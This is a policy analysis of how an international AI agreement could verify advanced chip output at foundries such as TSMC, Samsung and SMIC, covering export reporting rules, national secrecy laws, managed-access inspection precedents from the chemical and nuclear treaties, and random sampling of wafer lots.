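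The bureau chose transistor counts partly because of confidentiality. It understood that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that even the file might not show how well a chip performs. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can check the number of transistors with the packaging company. This is an encouraging precedent for a treaty because chips can be roughly classified without anyone reading the design. The classification is only rough because large chips made for other purposes can also exceed the limit.

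Under the rule, TSMC also gave the same bureau its customers' names and order quantities, which it had refused to do in 2021. A foundry that did not report could now lose the right to export the chips without a licence, and customers who wanted authorised status had to agree to the reporting. Their agreement met Taiwan's 2021 condition that customers must consent, although they had few alternatives.

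The reports would leave a large gap in a count of chips, however, because they cover authorised designers but not approved ones, and the four largest AI chip designers are all approved. The bureau designed the reports to find suspicious customers, which did not require the totals that a production cap would need.

### The rule's status and its effect on customers

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear whether the rule was binding. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the separate AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House Select Committee on China warned in August 2026 that foundries might take this as permission to also ignore the due diligence rule, but said that to its knowledge TSMC and others had complied with it. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply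 for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of the doubt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced chips. The rule also narrows the ways around the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through shell companies in third countries. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may suffer, because the packaging route had let chipmakers process orders from third-country designers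 quickly.

There is little sign that customers left because of the reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket for the 2025 rule lists only 15 public comments. TSMC's share of the foundry market rose from 52.9% in the second quarter of 2021 to 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. These figures are weak evidence that customers don't mind disclosure, since most have no comparable foundry to go to and the largest are exempt from the reports. Where business did end, TSMC seems to have ended it. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC cut ties with other firms over concerns like those about Sophgo, and CSIS cites reports that it stopped shipping orders for packaging at Chinese plants, even those of approved companies.

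### Codes in place of names

A verifier might get some of the benefit of customer names without holding them. The foundry would declare each customer's wafer starts under a code such as "customer 17", and the verifier would learn the name only after a defined event. This is untried in chip verification, and company accounts show that customers can be easy to identify despite such codes. TSMC's financial statements identify its largest customers only by letter, yet the press routinely reports what share of TSMC's sales comes from Apple.

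The invented fab's customer would be just as easy to identify. The fab's declaration would list 10,000 wafer starts a month for customer 17, with a die of 814 mm², and anyone who looked up that size would find Nvidia's H100.

The fab could avoid revealing the exact die size by declaring only that it lies between 750 and 858 mm², roughly the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. But the verifier needs the size to calculate output. By the formula from the first section, a wafer holds 69 dies at 750 mm² and 59 at 858 mm². To set a safe upper limit, the verifier has to assume 69 when the true number is 63. At 65% yield, this adds 39,000 working dies a month to the limit, more than the 31,500 that the fab could hide in the earlier example by understating its yield. The verifier could avoid this error by measuring a die itself, but that would reveal the exact size.

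Volume would often identify the customer even without the die size, because four designers take most of the world's advanced packaging and a verifier could easily match the largest codes to names. A code protects the customer best before a launch, when nobody outside can match the die to a known product. But once the chip is on sale and someone has measured it, the verifier can go back through its records and see the whole build-up to the launch, including any delays. Changing the codes every month would make this harder, but it would also stop the verifier from noticing that one customer was gradually accumulating chips.

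If the foundry made the codes by running each customer's name through a public scrambling function, the verifier could run a list of known chip designers through the same function and look for matches. TSMC has only about 500 customers, so this would take a computer less than a second. To prevent this, the function would need a secret key. A company that ordered from both TSMC and Samsung would also need the same code at each, or it could split its orders to look smaller. Someone would therefore have to hold the key for both foundries.

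When the verifier learns a customer's name depends on the trigger. If the trigger is the discovery of a die somewhere it should not be, customers keep their privacy unless something goes wrong, but the verifier may learn the name too late. In the Huawei case, TechInsights made its discovery after TSMC had delivered the wafers. A volume trigger would act sooner. For example, the verifier could learn the name of any customer that had no established record and ordered more than 500 wafers in a month. Sophgo's 33,000 wafers would exceed that limit if spread over two years, averaging almost 1,400 a month. But the verifier would have learned only Sophgo's name, and would still have had to investigate where the dies were going. A group with several front companies could also keep each one below the limit. Even a limit of one wafer would let a customer order a single wafer unnamed, and that wafer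 would carry more than enough working dies for a cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor.

Codes therefore protect small, unfamiliar designers well and large, well-known ones poorly, although a front company is more likely to be small and unfamiliar. The American rule instead demands names and quantities from the less familiar designers and leaves the large ones out of its reports. A treaty could treat unfamiliar customers the same way, but it would still need the large designers' quantities. Since it could hardly hide whose quantities they were, it would have to protect the monthly figures themselves.

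## National secrecy laws and the positions of TSMC, Samsung and SMIC

TSMC, Samsung and SMIC can each choose to show an inspector their own trade secrets, but only the state can decide who sees a state secret. Anyone who reveals one without permission commits a crime, even if the company agreed. Taiwan and South Korea treat advanced chip technology as an intermediate category, in which companies own the secrets but the government restricts their transfer abroad. In China, the government can classify the technology as a state secret. A verifier would therefore have to negotiate with the three companies and their governments, including Taiwan's, which has no seat at the United Nations.

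### TSMC and Taiwan's National Security Act

Taiwan's legislature amended the National Security Act in May 2022 to punish economic espionage. The law firm TIPLO describes the new offence in *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). The offence covers taking trade secrets about "national core critical technologies" by means such as theft, fraud, coercion or unauthorised copying, and then using or disclosing them, for the benefit of China, Hong Kong, Macau, a hostile foreign force or any foreign country. Offenders face five to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million (up to about US$3.2 million). Attempts are also punishable, according to Chambers and Partners' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). Prosecutors have used the Act in the recent TSMC cases.

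The cabinet announces which technologies qualify. The main test, according to Lee and Li, another Taiwanese law firm, is whether a technology's outflow would significantly damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. The first list had 22 technologies, including chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres and below and the packaging of different kinds of chips together, as Taipei Times' *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison* reported. By the end of November 2025 the list had grown to 42, about a quarter of them related to semiconductors, according to Managing IP's *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*.

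The Act does not make TSMC's recipes state secrets. The offence depends on someone taking or copying a secret improperly, so it shouldn't apply when TSMC itself agrees to share one. Taiwan's separate law for classified information, *The Classified National Security Information Protection Act* (2003), covers only information that the government owns or controls. TSMC already runs a 4-nanometre process in Arizona, well inside the listed range. The government still reviews TSMC's large foreign investments and controls exports of sensitive technology.

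The Act could cause more trouble for TSMC's engineers than for the company. If TSMC allowed inspectors to ask about wafer counts, and an engineer also answered a question about an etching step, the engineer would have disclosed a listed secret to foreigners without permission. The engineer might fear prosecution even if a court would probably acquit. Employee interviews, which some verification proposals include, would yield little if engineers had this fear. Taiwan could solve this by passing an exemption for answers to inspectors. The exemption would have to cover inspectors of every nationality, because the offence applies to disclosure for the benefit of the United States as well as China. A commentary in the Taipei Times predicted in 2021 that a secrecy law of this kind would lead the government to scrutinise any country that could threaten Taiwan's industrial lead.

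### A treaty seat for Taiwan

A treaty would normally bind TSMC through its government, but most countries have no diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China claims the island and would oppose Taiwan signing as a state, while Taiwan would reject a signature by China on its behalf. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge, although the most important factories it would cover are in Taiwan.

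Nuclear inspections offer a way around this. American officials originally inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a 1955 cooperation agreement. In 1964 the two governments transferred the job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Taiwan left the agency in 1971, after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, but has continued to accept inspections, according to *IAEA*, by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

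The current three-way agreement dates from 1971. In the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), the arrangement works as follows:

1. Taiwan and the United States jointly notify the IAEA of nuclear material or equipment that moves between them, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
2. The IAEA adds it to an inventory, inspects it, and sends both governments a copy of the inventory every year.
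3. The United States suspends its own right to inspect anything in Taiwan's inventory.
4. If the IAEA can no longer verify that an item is in peaceful use, the item drops off the inventory and the American right revives. The IAEA may give the United States information to help it exercise that right.

Taiwan and its partners have since updated the arrangement without treating Taiwan as a recognised state. In 1998 Taiwan's nuclear regulator accepted stricter inspections through an exchange of letters with the IAEA. In 2014 a new nuclear agreement with the United States replaced the bilateral one from 1972. The two unofficial offices that serve in place of embassies signed it, and the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2014) refers to the governments only as "the authorities they represent".

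A chip agreement could copy this structure. Taiwan would promise the United States access, and the two would hand inspections over to the treaty's technical body. The United States would have similar leverage, since TSMC depends on American chipmaking tools and design software much as Taiwan's reactors depended on American nuclear supplies.

The arrangement would suit China less. If the technical body failed, the right to inspect TSMC would revert to the United States, whose companies buy most of TSMC's AI chips and would gain from any undeclared production. China has tolerated the IAEA's work in Taiwan since joining the agency in 1984, but it had no comparable reason to suspect that Washington would help Taiwan cheat on nuclear inspections. China would probably want its own inspectors in TSMC's fabs, and Taiwan would probably refuse them.

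The nuclear record also shows that a workable legal arrangement does not guarantee detection. Taiwan worked secretly towards nuclear weapons while under inspection. The United States forced it to stop in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist working for the CIA defected with evidence.

### Samsung and South Korea's core technologies

South Korea has protected "national core technologies" by law since 2007. The trade ministry designates technologies whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy, and the list includes advanced memory and foundry processes. A company needs the ministry's approval to export a listed technology that it developed with state research money. If it paid for the research itself, it only has to notify the ministry, but the ministry can still block the export. It is unclear whether showing a process to a visiting inspector would count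 as an export, so Samsung should allow for the possibility that it would.

The designation can also limit job moves between Korean companies. Korean courts rarely stop people from changing jobs, but Asia Business Daily's *Going to SK hynix?* reports that in 2026 one restricted two former Samsung employees from working for SK Hynix, partly because flash memory design is a national core technology.

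A dispute over workplace safety reports shows how these rules can affect ordinary factory records. To claim compensation, workers at Samsung's chip plants who had developed leukaemia and lymphoma needed evidence of what they had been exposed to. South Korean employers must measure hazardous substances in the workplace and report the results to the labour authorities. In 2018 Banolim, a group that supports the workers, asked for the 1994 to 2015 reports on Samsung's Giheung plant and other plants. Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit* and an earlier article in the same newspaper report the decisions that followed.

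| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Labour ministry | Release the reports |
| April 2018 | Trade ministry's semiconductor committee | An expert could infer core technologies from the process names, chemicals and quantities in the reports |
| July 2018 | Central Administrative Appeals Commission | Withhold process names, the purpose of each chemical, monthly quantities and work locations |
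| August 2019 | Suwon District Court | Partly in Samsung's favour |
| April 2021 | Supreme Court | Partly in Banolim's favour |

In an earlier case about a different safety document, a court withheld part of the text because it contained "optimized data" from Samsung's long-term research. A member of parliament had already read an excerpt aloud at a public hearing, according to Seohoi Stephanie Park in *Battle's Not Over for Samsung Leukemia Victims*.

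Parliament changed the law while the dispute was still in the courts. Since February 2020, government bodies have had to keep information about national core technologies secret unless its release would pose no risk to national security or the economy. The amended law also forbids people who lawfully receive industrial technology from using or disclosing it for any purpose other than the one it was provided for. Campaigners objected that a sick worker who obtained exposure data for a compensation claim could break the law by showing it to a colleague with the same illness.

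Samsung's argument had some merit, because a list of chemicals with the quantity used at each step reveals something about the manufacturing recipe, and a competitor would understand it better than a patient would. But the Commission withheld much of what the workers needed, since a chemical's name is weak evidence if nobody can tell where in the plant it was used.

A verifier would face the same problem. Baker suggested checking a fab's purchases of materials for signs of undeclared production, but an inspector would need the monthly chemical quantities that the Commission withheld. Totals for a whole plant would reveal less than figures for each process, and might still show that a fab was processing more wafers than it declared. If the 2020 rule against using information for other purposes applied to inspectors, an inspector who received the totals to check a declaration could not lawfully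 pass them to a chipmaker in their own country, although South Korea would struggle to enforce this abroad.

### SMIC and Chinese secrecy law

China's State Secrets Law covers matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests", in the translation by LexisNexis China, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). An authority must identify these matters through a legal procedure and limit who may know them and for how long. The 2024 revision kept this broad definition, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). It also mentions "work secrets", a looser category of sensitive information, but Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* explains that this category applies mainly to government bodies.

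SMIC's yields are therefore not automatically state secrets, but an outsider can't easily tell whether an official has classified them. Work for military customers or on state research projects would be an obvious candidate for classification. This is an inference from the law's breadth and SMIC's importance to Chinese industrial policy. If it is right, a SMIC manager could face prosecution for answering a question that a TSMC manager could answer with the company's permission.

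The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies even to unclassified data. Article 36 forbids any organisation or person in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement authority without official approval. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) interprets this ban as covering all data, not only sensitive data. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021).

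The article may not apply to a treaty's technical body, because such a body is neither a court nor a police force. It also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined, according to China Justice Observer's translation. An agreement China had signed could therefore provide the approval the law requires.

In April 2026 China's cabinet added regulations on supply chain security. Article 13 concerns people who investigate supply chains or collect information about them in China. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, calls it an explicit prohibition on unauthorised investigations, but its own translation only provides for action against people who break existing rules. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* also reads the article in this narrower way. Steptoe expects Chinese suppliers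 to become more reluctant to answer foreign companies' questions, but thinks checks under multilateral frameworks that China belongs to are more likely to be acceptable. Chinese law therefore makes a foreign government's own inspection of SMIC much harder than one under a treaty.

### What an inspection of SMIC could expose

US export controls give SMIC a reason for secrecy that TSMC and Samsung mostly lack. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it controlled American goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex" (quoted by GW Thompson Law). Wilson Sonsini explains that the bureau normally refuses licences for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. SMIC has since made 7-nanometre chips for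 Huawei, which is also on the Entity List.

An inspector who counted wafers at SMIC would also see the machines, and the manufacturer could use a serial number to trace a machine to its original buyer. Service records could identify companies that supply spare parts despite export controls, and order records would identify SMIC's customers. Washington would also learn from the Chinese-made machines which foreign tools SMIC could already replace and which it still needs.

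The United States could use any of this to restrict SMIC further or to put its suppliers on the Entity List. This is an inference about US behavior, based on how export controls work. An agreement wouldn't necessarily remove the risk, because even the draft by Scher and colleagues relies on export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. The parties could promise not to use inspection findings for unrelated sanctions, but that promise would be hard to police because the United States could say it had learned about a supplier from its own intelligence.

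SMIC might therefore refuse to show its service records even if it had declared every wafer. TSMC risks less if its machines are identified, because it buys them openly.

### American reviews of fabs in China

American officials have already inspected chip plants in China, with Beijing's consent. In June 2007 the US Department of Commerce introduced the validated end-user scheme, which let approved companies in China import certain chipmaking tools and materials without a licence for each shipment. A company had to agree in writing to on-site reviews by American officials. It also had to keep records of the quantity, location, value and use of what it imported, and often had to send regular reports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*.

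The reviews could give officials access to sensitive information. Commerce told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that an approved company might have a system for tracking orders so that officials could check its customer lists on site. The conditions of a company's approval could also restrict what kinds of chips it made with the imported tools. But the scheme was meant to keep American tools in civilian use, and it did not require the records or reviews to show how many chips a plant produced.

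China objected at first. In October 2007, the same month Washington approved the first five companies, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that companies in China could not host foreign officials for export control investigations without the ministry's permission. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) recommended that the US Commerce Department suspend the scheme until the two governments had agreed on terms for the reviews. The department had no written procedure for the reviews at that point, and its export control officer in Beijing told the auditors it was unclear how one would work.

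A senior ministry official told the GAO in March 2008 that the reviews should take place either under a 2004 understanding on visits to importers or under a new agreement. The two governments reached an agreement in January 2009, and the reviews began. The agreement is a precedent for Chinese consent, but its text is classified, so treaty drafters cannot copy its wording.

SMIC itself belonged to the scheme, so it had agreed to American reviews of its approved plants in return for easier access to tools. It left in December 2016 at its own request, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) says the removal was not a response to "activities of concern". SMIC's membership is a poor guide to what it would accept today, because it predates the sanctions on the company.

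Samsung and SK Hynix, which have large memory plants in China, stayed in the scheme longer. In August 2025 the bureau decided to remove their Chinese subsidiaries, along with a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had acquired from Intel. According to GovCon Exec's *BIS Ends Export Loophole Allowing Semiconductor Tech Shipments to China Without License*, the bureau called the arrangement a loophole that no American-owned fab had enjoyed. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), it estimated that the change would add 1,000 licence applications a year.

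The approvals ended on 31 December 2025, as did TSMC's exemption for its Chinese plant. Reuters had reported a day earlier that Washington had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring in tools during 2026 (Business Recorder, 2025). Washington now reassesses the approvals every year, according to eeNews Europe's *Samsung, SK Hynix China operations approved by US*.

Export licences are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the new ones include a right to inspect. The new licences do give Washington leverage more often, since a company that turned officials away could lose its supply of tools at the next renewal. A treaty verifier would have this leverage only if the treaty made access to tools or materials depend on cooperation.

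### Telling a sincere objection from a cover for cheating

Honest and cheating fabs can give the same reason for refusing a request, so a refusal alone reveals little. Suppose a verifier makes 1,000 requests for yield data, 50 of them to cheating fabs. If 90% of the cheating fabs object, and 60% of the honest ones also object because yield data is valuable, the verifier receives 45 objections from cheating fabs and 570 from honest ones. Cheating fabs then account for about 7% of the objections, compared with 5% of the requests.

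The verifier then asks each objector to propose another way to check its output. Suppose that 90% of the honest objectors propose one that would work, but only a third of the cheats do. That leaves 57 honest fabs and 30 cheats without a workable proposal, so about 34% of that group are cheats. Among the fabs with a workable proposal, less than 3% are cheats. The percentages are invented, but cheats will make up a larger share of the group without a workable proposal whenever honest fabs find it easier than cheats to suggest a check that would work.

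American export rules once applied this idea to foreign companies that held a broad type of licence. If a company's national law prevented American officials from inspecting its records, the company had to propose another way for them to check its compliance, and the officials had to approve the alternative.

The Chinese commerce ministry's behaviour in 2007 and 2008 was fairly consistent with a sincere objection. After imposing its ban, the ministry offered two routes to a review and eventually agreed to one, which suggests that it mainly wanted control over foreign officials on Chinese territory. The ban's timing did look suspicious, because it came in the same month as the first approvals.

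China's later behaviour is harder to interpret. Before October 2022, it had not allowed a check on American exports for more than two years, according to an American official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The US government then announced that it could put a company on the Entity List if officials could not complete a check within 60 days, and over the next year American officials completed more than 130 checks. Another official had already noticed a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry by December 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

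The figures suggest that no Chinese law had made the checks impossible, since the ministry could allow them once refusal carried a heavy penalty. They don't prove that the earlier refusals hid violations. China had strict pandemic controls for most of that period, and a government may give way on a real concern if the penalty is severe enough. A verifier that relied on penalties alone would gain access to more sites but learn little about why it had been refused before.

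Once an agreement was in force, governments would have a weaker excuse than companies for citing secrecy laws to refuse inspections. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. If China ratified an agreement and then cited the Data Security Law to keep inspectors out of SMIC, the verifier could reasonably ask why China had not changed the law or issued the necessary approval. SMIC's managers could still be citing the law sincerely, because they would face punishment for admitting inspectors until the government acted. Taiwan would need to commit, in its agreement with the United States, not to use its own law this way.

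The verifier also has to judge whether a proposed alternative would catch the kind of cheating in question. Suppose the invented fab refuses to reveal its yield, which it could understate to hide 31,500 working dies a month. If it offers to let inspectors count the good dies that leave for packaging, the count will include the hidden dies, as long as inspectors can watch every exit. Electricity bills would not reveal the hidden dies, because a working die takes as much power to make as a faulty one.

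## Managed access: limiting what inspectors see

Managed access is inspection under negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, ask, record and take away. The host may hide things, but it must then help the inspectors answer their question in another way. The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. Its inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), regularly visit commercial chemical plants whose owners have trade secrets to protect. Nobody has yet used these methods to check the output of a chip fab.

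### What the host may hide and what it owes

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers challenge inspections, which a member state can request when it suspects another of cheating. The host state negotiates with the inspectors over where they may go, what they may do there and what information it will provide. It may protect equipment, documents and areas that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

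In return, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion by other means. It must also try to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must assess in their report how much access they got and how far it allowed them to do their job, so a host that covers too much can't expect to be cleared.

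Some arms control treaties let the host refuse access outright. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which lets a host deny access to "sensitive points" and to any container with at least one dimension under two metres. The host's escorts must say whether the place or container holds any weapons that the treaty limits, but the inspectors have to take their word for it. The two-metre rule makes sense for tanks, which are too big to fit in such containers. A carrier of 25 wafers is less than half a metre across, so a chip agreement couldn't exempt small containers.

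Managed access also differs from a guided tour, in which the host chooses the route and visitors have no right to check what they are told. Chemical inspections often begin with a tour. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UK National Authority, which escorts OPCW inspectors in Britain, the tour helps the inspectors write a plan of the areas they want to examine. They then discuss the plan with their escorts and the company. The host can still influence the route, but the inspectors can ask about areas outside it.

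No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the same guide, although the United Kingdom and others have held practice exercises with the OPCW. Part X is therefore untested in a real dispute. Practical experience comes from routine inspections of declared plants, where hosts use much the same protective measures under less pressure.

### The tools in the chemical treaty

Part X gives examples of what a host may do to protect its secrets:

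- remove sensitive papers from offices
- shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and switch off devices that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the substances those chemicals break down into
- offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of rooms or items within a building
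- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

A host can protect a secret and still answer the inspectors' question by limiting how samples are analyzed. A laboratory instrument could identify every ingredient in a sample, including a secret catalyst, but the inspectors only need to know whether the sample contains a listed chemical.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* adds rules for inspectors. They may ask only for what they need, and may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. The host can keep photographs and plans locked up at the plant if the inspectors need them only there. Staff also sign individual secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annexes are as legally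 binding as the treaty's main articles.

Two of these rules would protect a foundry less than they protect a chemical company. Five years is a long time to protect a yield figure but may be too short for a process recipe, which can stay valuable for much longer. The annex imposes a general duty of silence with no end date, but the individual agreements expire. The OPCW also tries to store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. This helps when inspectors visit many similar plants, but it would do little for TSMC, because only two or three plants run the process behind most AI processors.

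Part X also bars citizens of the host state and citizens of the state that requested the inspection from joining the team. Under the same rules, if the United States requested an inspection of SMIC's fabs, no American could be an inspector. The United States could send an observer, but China would decide how much of the site the observer saw.

### The nuclear version

The IAEA's Additional Protocol has a shorter rule that explicitly mentions commercial secrets. Since 1997, the IAEA has asked states to sign this protocol, which lets its inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities in more places. By the end of 2025, 144 states had one in force (IAEA, 2026).

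Article 7 of the model text lets a state request managed access to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". The arrangements must still let the agency do whatever is necessary for "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

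*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces how governments arrived at the protocol's wording on managed access. Germany wanted to include classified information as a reason for limiting access, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified. Australia had first suggested national security as a reason but later decided the phrase was open to too many interpretations. The negotiators left out both terms. A chip agreement would face the same problem, because Taiwan, South Korea and China could each describe almost any record from an advanced fab as a matter of national security.

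The negotiators also agreed that the state decides which information is commercially sensitive and the agency decides which inspection activities are necessary. Article 7 does not include the agency's power to decide this. Greece proposed adding it, and the chairman replied that everyone already understood it. The drafters of a chip agreement would do better to write it down, since a government under suspicion might later dispute an unwritten understanding.

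This division works well for process recipes, because inspectors can count wafers without seeing them. It works badly for yields, because TSMC could reasonably call them commercially sensitive and the verifier could just as reasonably call them necessary. Article 7 would favour the verifier, but TSMC might then persuade its government not to sign.

An older part of the IAEA's rules can avoid some of these conflicts. Inspectors divide a nuclear plant into areas and keep accounts of the material entering and leaving each one. If a process step is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a special area around it. The inspectors then check what crosses the boundary and don't need to know what happens inside.

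A fab could draw a boundary of this kind around its whole production floor:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + change in the number inside

The inspectors would need to count the wafers inside the fab from time to time. The hypothetical fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes about three months to finish each one, so it would hold about 30,000 wafers in 1,200 carriers. Anyone who knew the start rate could divide the count by it to get the production time, but revealing that would do much less harm than revealing a recipe.

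### Marking secrets before a visit

To protect its secrets during an inspection, a company must work out beforehand where they are. The United States has detailed rules for this, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers alongside its export controls. The legal term for such secrets is confidential business information. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* defines the term to include prices, research data, plant designs, operating methods and any figure that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or makes.

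The procedure has three steps:

1. The company files its declaration. BIS has already decided which boxes on the forms ask for confidential information. If the company wants to protect anything else, it must identify it in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would help competitors.
2. Before the visit, the company tells the host team, the government officials who escort the inspectors, which information at the plant is confidential. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* warns that the officials will not give special treatment to anything the company fails to identify.
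3. The host team decides whether the inspectors need the information. If they don't, the company can remove or cover it. If they do, they see it, and the government marks it "protected" or "highly protected" to restrict who can read it at the OPCW.

Marking information as confidential doesn't guarantee that a company can keep it from inspectors. The quantity of a chemical that a plant produces counts as confidential, but inspectors often come to check it. A fab's wafer starts for each product would probably also be confidential but open to inspection. The label would determine how the number was handled after inspectors had seen it.

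Members of Congress might also see a foundry's confidential information. American law requires the government to give confidential information from chemical inspections to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks in writing. The committee generally may not publish the information. A foundry with a plant in Arizona might still object to a similar rule for chips, because members of Congress also take an interest in Intel's business.

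The handbook's advice largely follows Part X, but adds a technique called "hide in place", in which the company leaves a sensitive machine where it is and plans the route or presentation so that inspectors don't pay attention to it. This is harder to reconcile with the duty to offer an alternative than shrouding the machine, because inspectors can't ask for another way to check something they never noticed.

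### A walk through a fab

The following design exercise applies the treaty's tools to six areas of the invented fab. It does not describe any existing inspection.

| Area | What inspectors see | What the fab covers | What they can still find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowning room | The entrances to the production floor | Staff lists and entry records | Whether the entrances match the building's plan |
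| Lithography | One or two rooms that they pick from a floor plan | Nameplates, screens, mask labels and chemical bottles | Whether each room has its declared purpose |
| Wafer storage | Every carrier, and the codes on the wafers in those they choose | Customers' names and process steps | Whether each chosen lot is on the fab's list |
| Control room | One screen with lot codes, start dates and status | All other screens, including recipes and yields | Whether the fab's records account for the lots they saw |
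| Test | Wafers that enter, leave or go to scrap | Test results and maps of faulty dies | Whether any wafers have disappeared |
| Shipping | Every box, and the contents of those they choose | Addresses, customers' names and prices | Whether the number of dies leaving matches the declaration |

Everyone who enters the production floor changes into a cleanroom suit in the gowning room, so inspectors could leave their phones and cameras there. Any shrouds used to hide equipment would have to be suitable for a cleanroom, because ordinary cloth sheds fibres that can ruin wafers, and a large cover could disturb the flow of filtered air.

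Even a brief look at the lithography area can reveal too much, because the number of EUV machines is a clue to the recipe. The machines are the size of a bus, so a shroud would hide a nameplate but not the machine itself. The floor plan should therefore show the rooms but not the machines in them, and inspectors should enter only a few of the rooms. They could also leave lithography until last and skip it if the wafer counts agree. This order fits Part X, under which inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable.

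The control room raises the opposite problem, because a fab could prepare a screen showing false data. Inspectors can guard against this by choosing some carriers on the floor and asking to see their records, which could reveal lots that the fab never recorded. They can also choose some records and ask to see the carriers, which could reveal records of lots that don't exist.

A chip agreement would need stricter rules on what leaves a site than the chemical treaty provides. Under Part X, the host must start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, though it can delay their access to the site for up to 108 hours. The inspectors can examine departing vehicles under managed access, but not private cars or people on foot. This exemption does little harm when the suspected goods are tonnes of chemicals, but one employee could carry about 1,000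 working AI dies to a car in a single box of wafers. A chip agreement would therefore have to allow searches of staff and their cars, which would be much more intrusive than recording the vehicles that leave.

No combination of covers protects the yield completely. If inspectors count 10,000 wafers in storage and 409,500 good dies in shipping, anyone who knows that each wafer holds 63 dies can calculate the 65% yield. The fab could let one inspector count the wafers and another count the dies, but both work for the same organisation and could combine their counts.

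Managed access could also limit inspectors to one of the two counts, wafers or dies. If the verifier can count only wafers, it has to assume that all 630,000 dies work, which is 54% more than the true number. A die count alone is right only if no dies leave by another route, and the verifier would have no wafer count to reveal any that did. A shroud can't solve this, but an instrument that compared the two counts without displaying either might.

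### Opening lots at random

Random selective access lets inspectors learn about a whole fab from a small part of it. The host decides how many things they may look at, and the inspectors decide which ones.

The invented fab divides its 10,000 monthly wafers into 400 lots of 25, each in its own carrier. Suppose that 20 of the 400 lots are missing from its declaration, and that the inspectors open 50 carriers at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that they miss all 20 is

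C(380, 50) / C(400, 50) ≈ 0.065

The probability of finding at least one undeclared lot is about 0.94, even though the fab keeps 350 of its 400 carriers closed. This probability depends heavily on how many lots the fab hides. The last column of the table assumes that the fab hides the same number every month and that the inspectors make a new selection of carriers each time.

| Undeclared lots per month | Working dies in them | Chance of finding at least one that month | Chance over 12 months |
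|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| 5 | about 5,100 | 0.49 | over 0.99 |
| 20 | about 20,500 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

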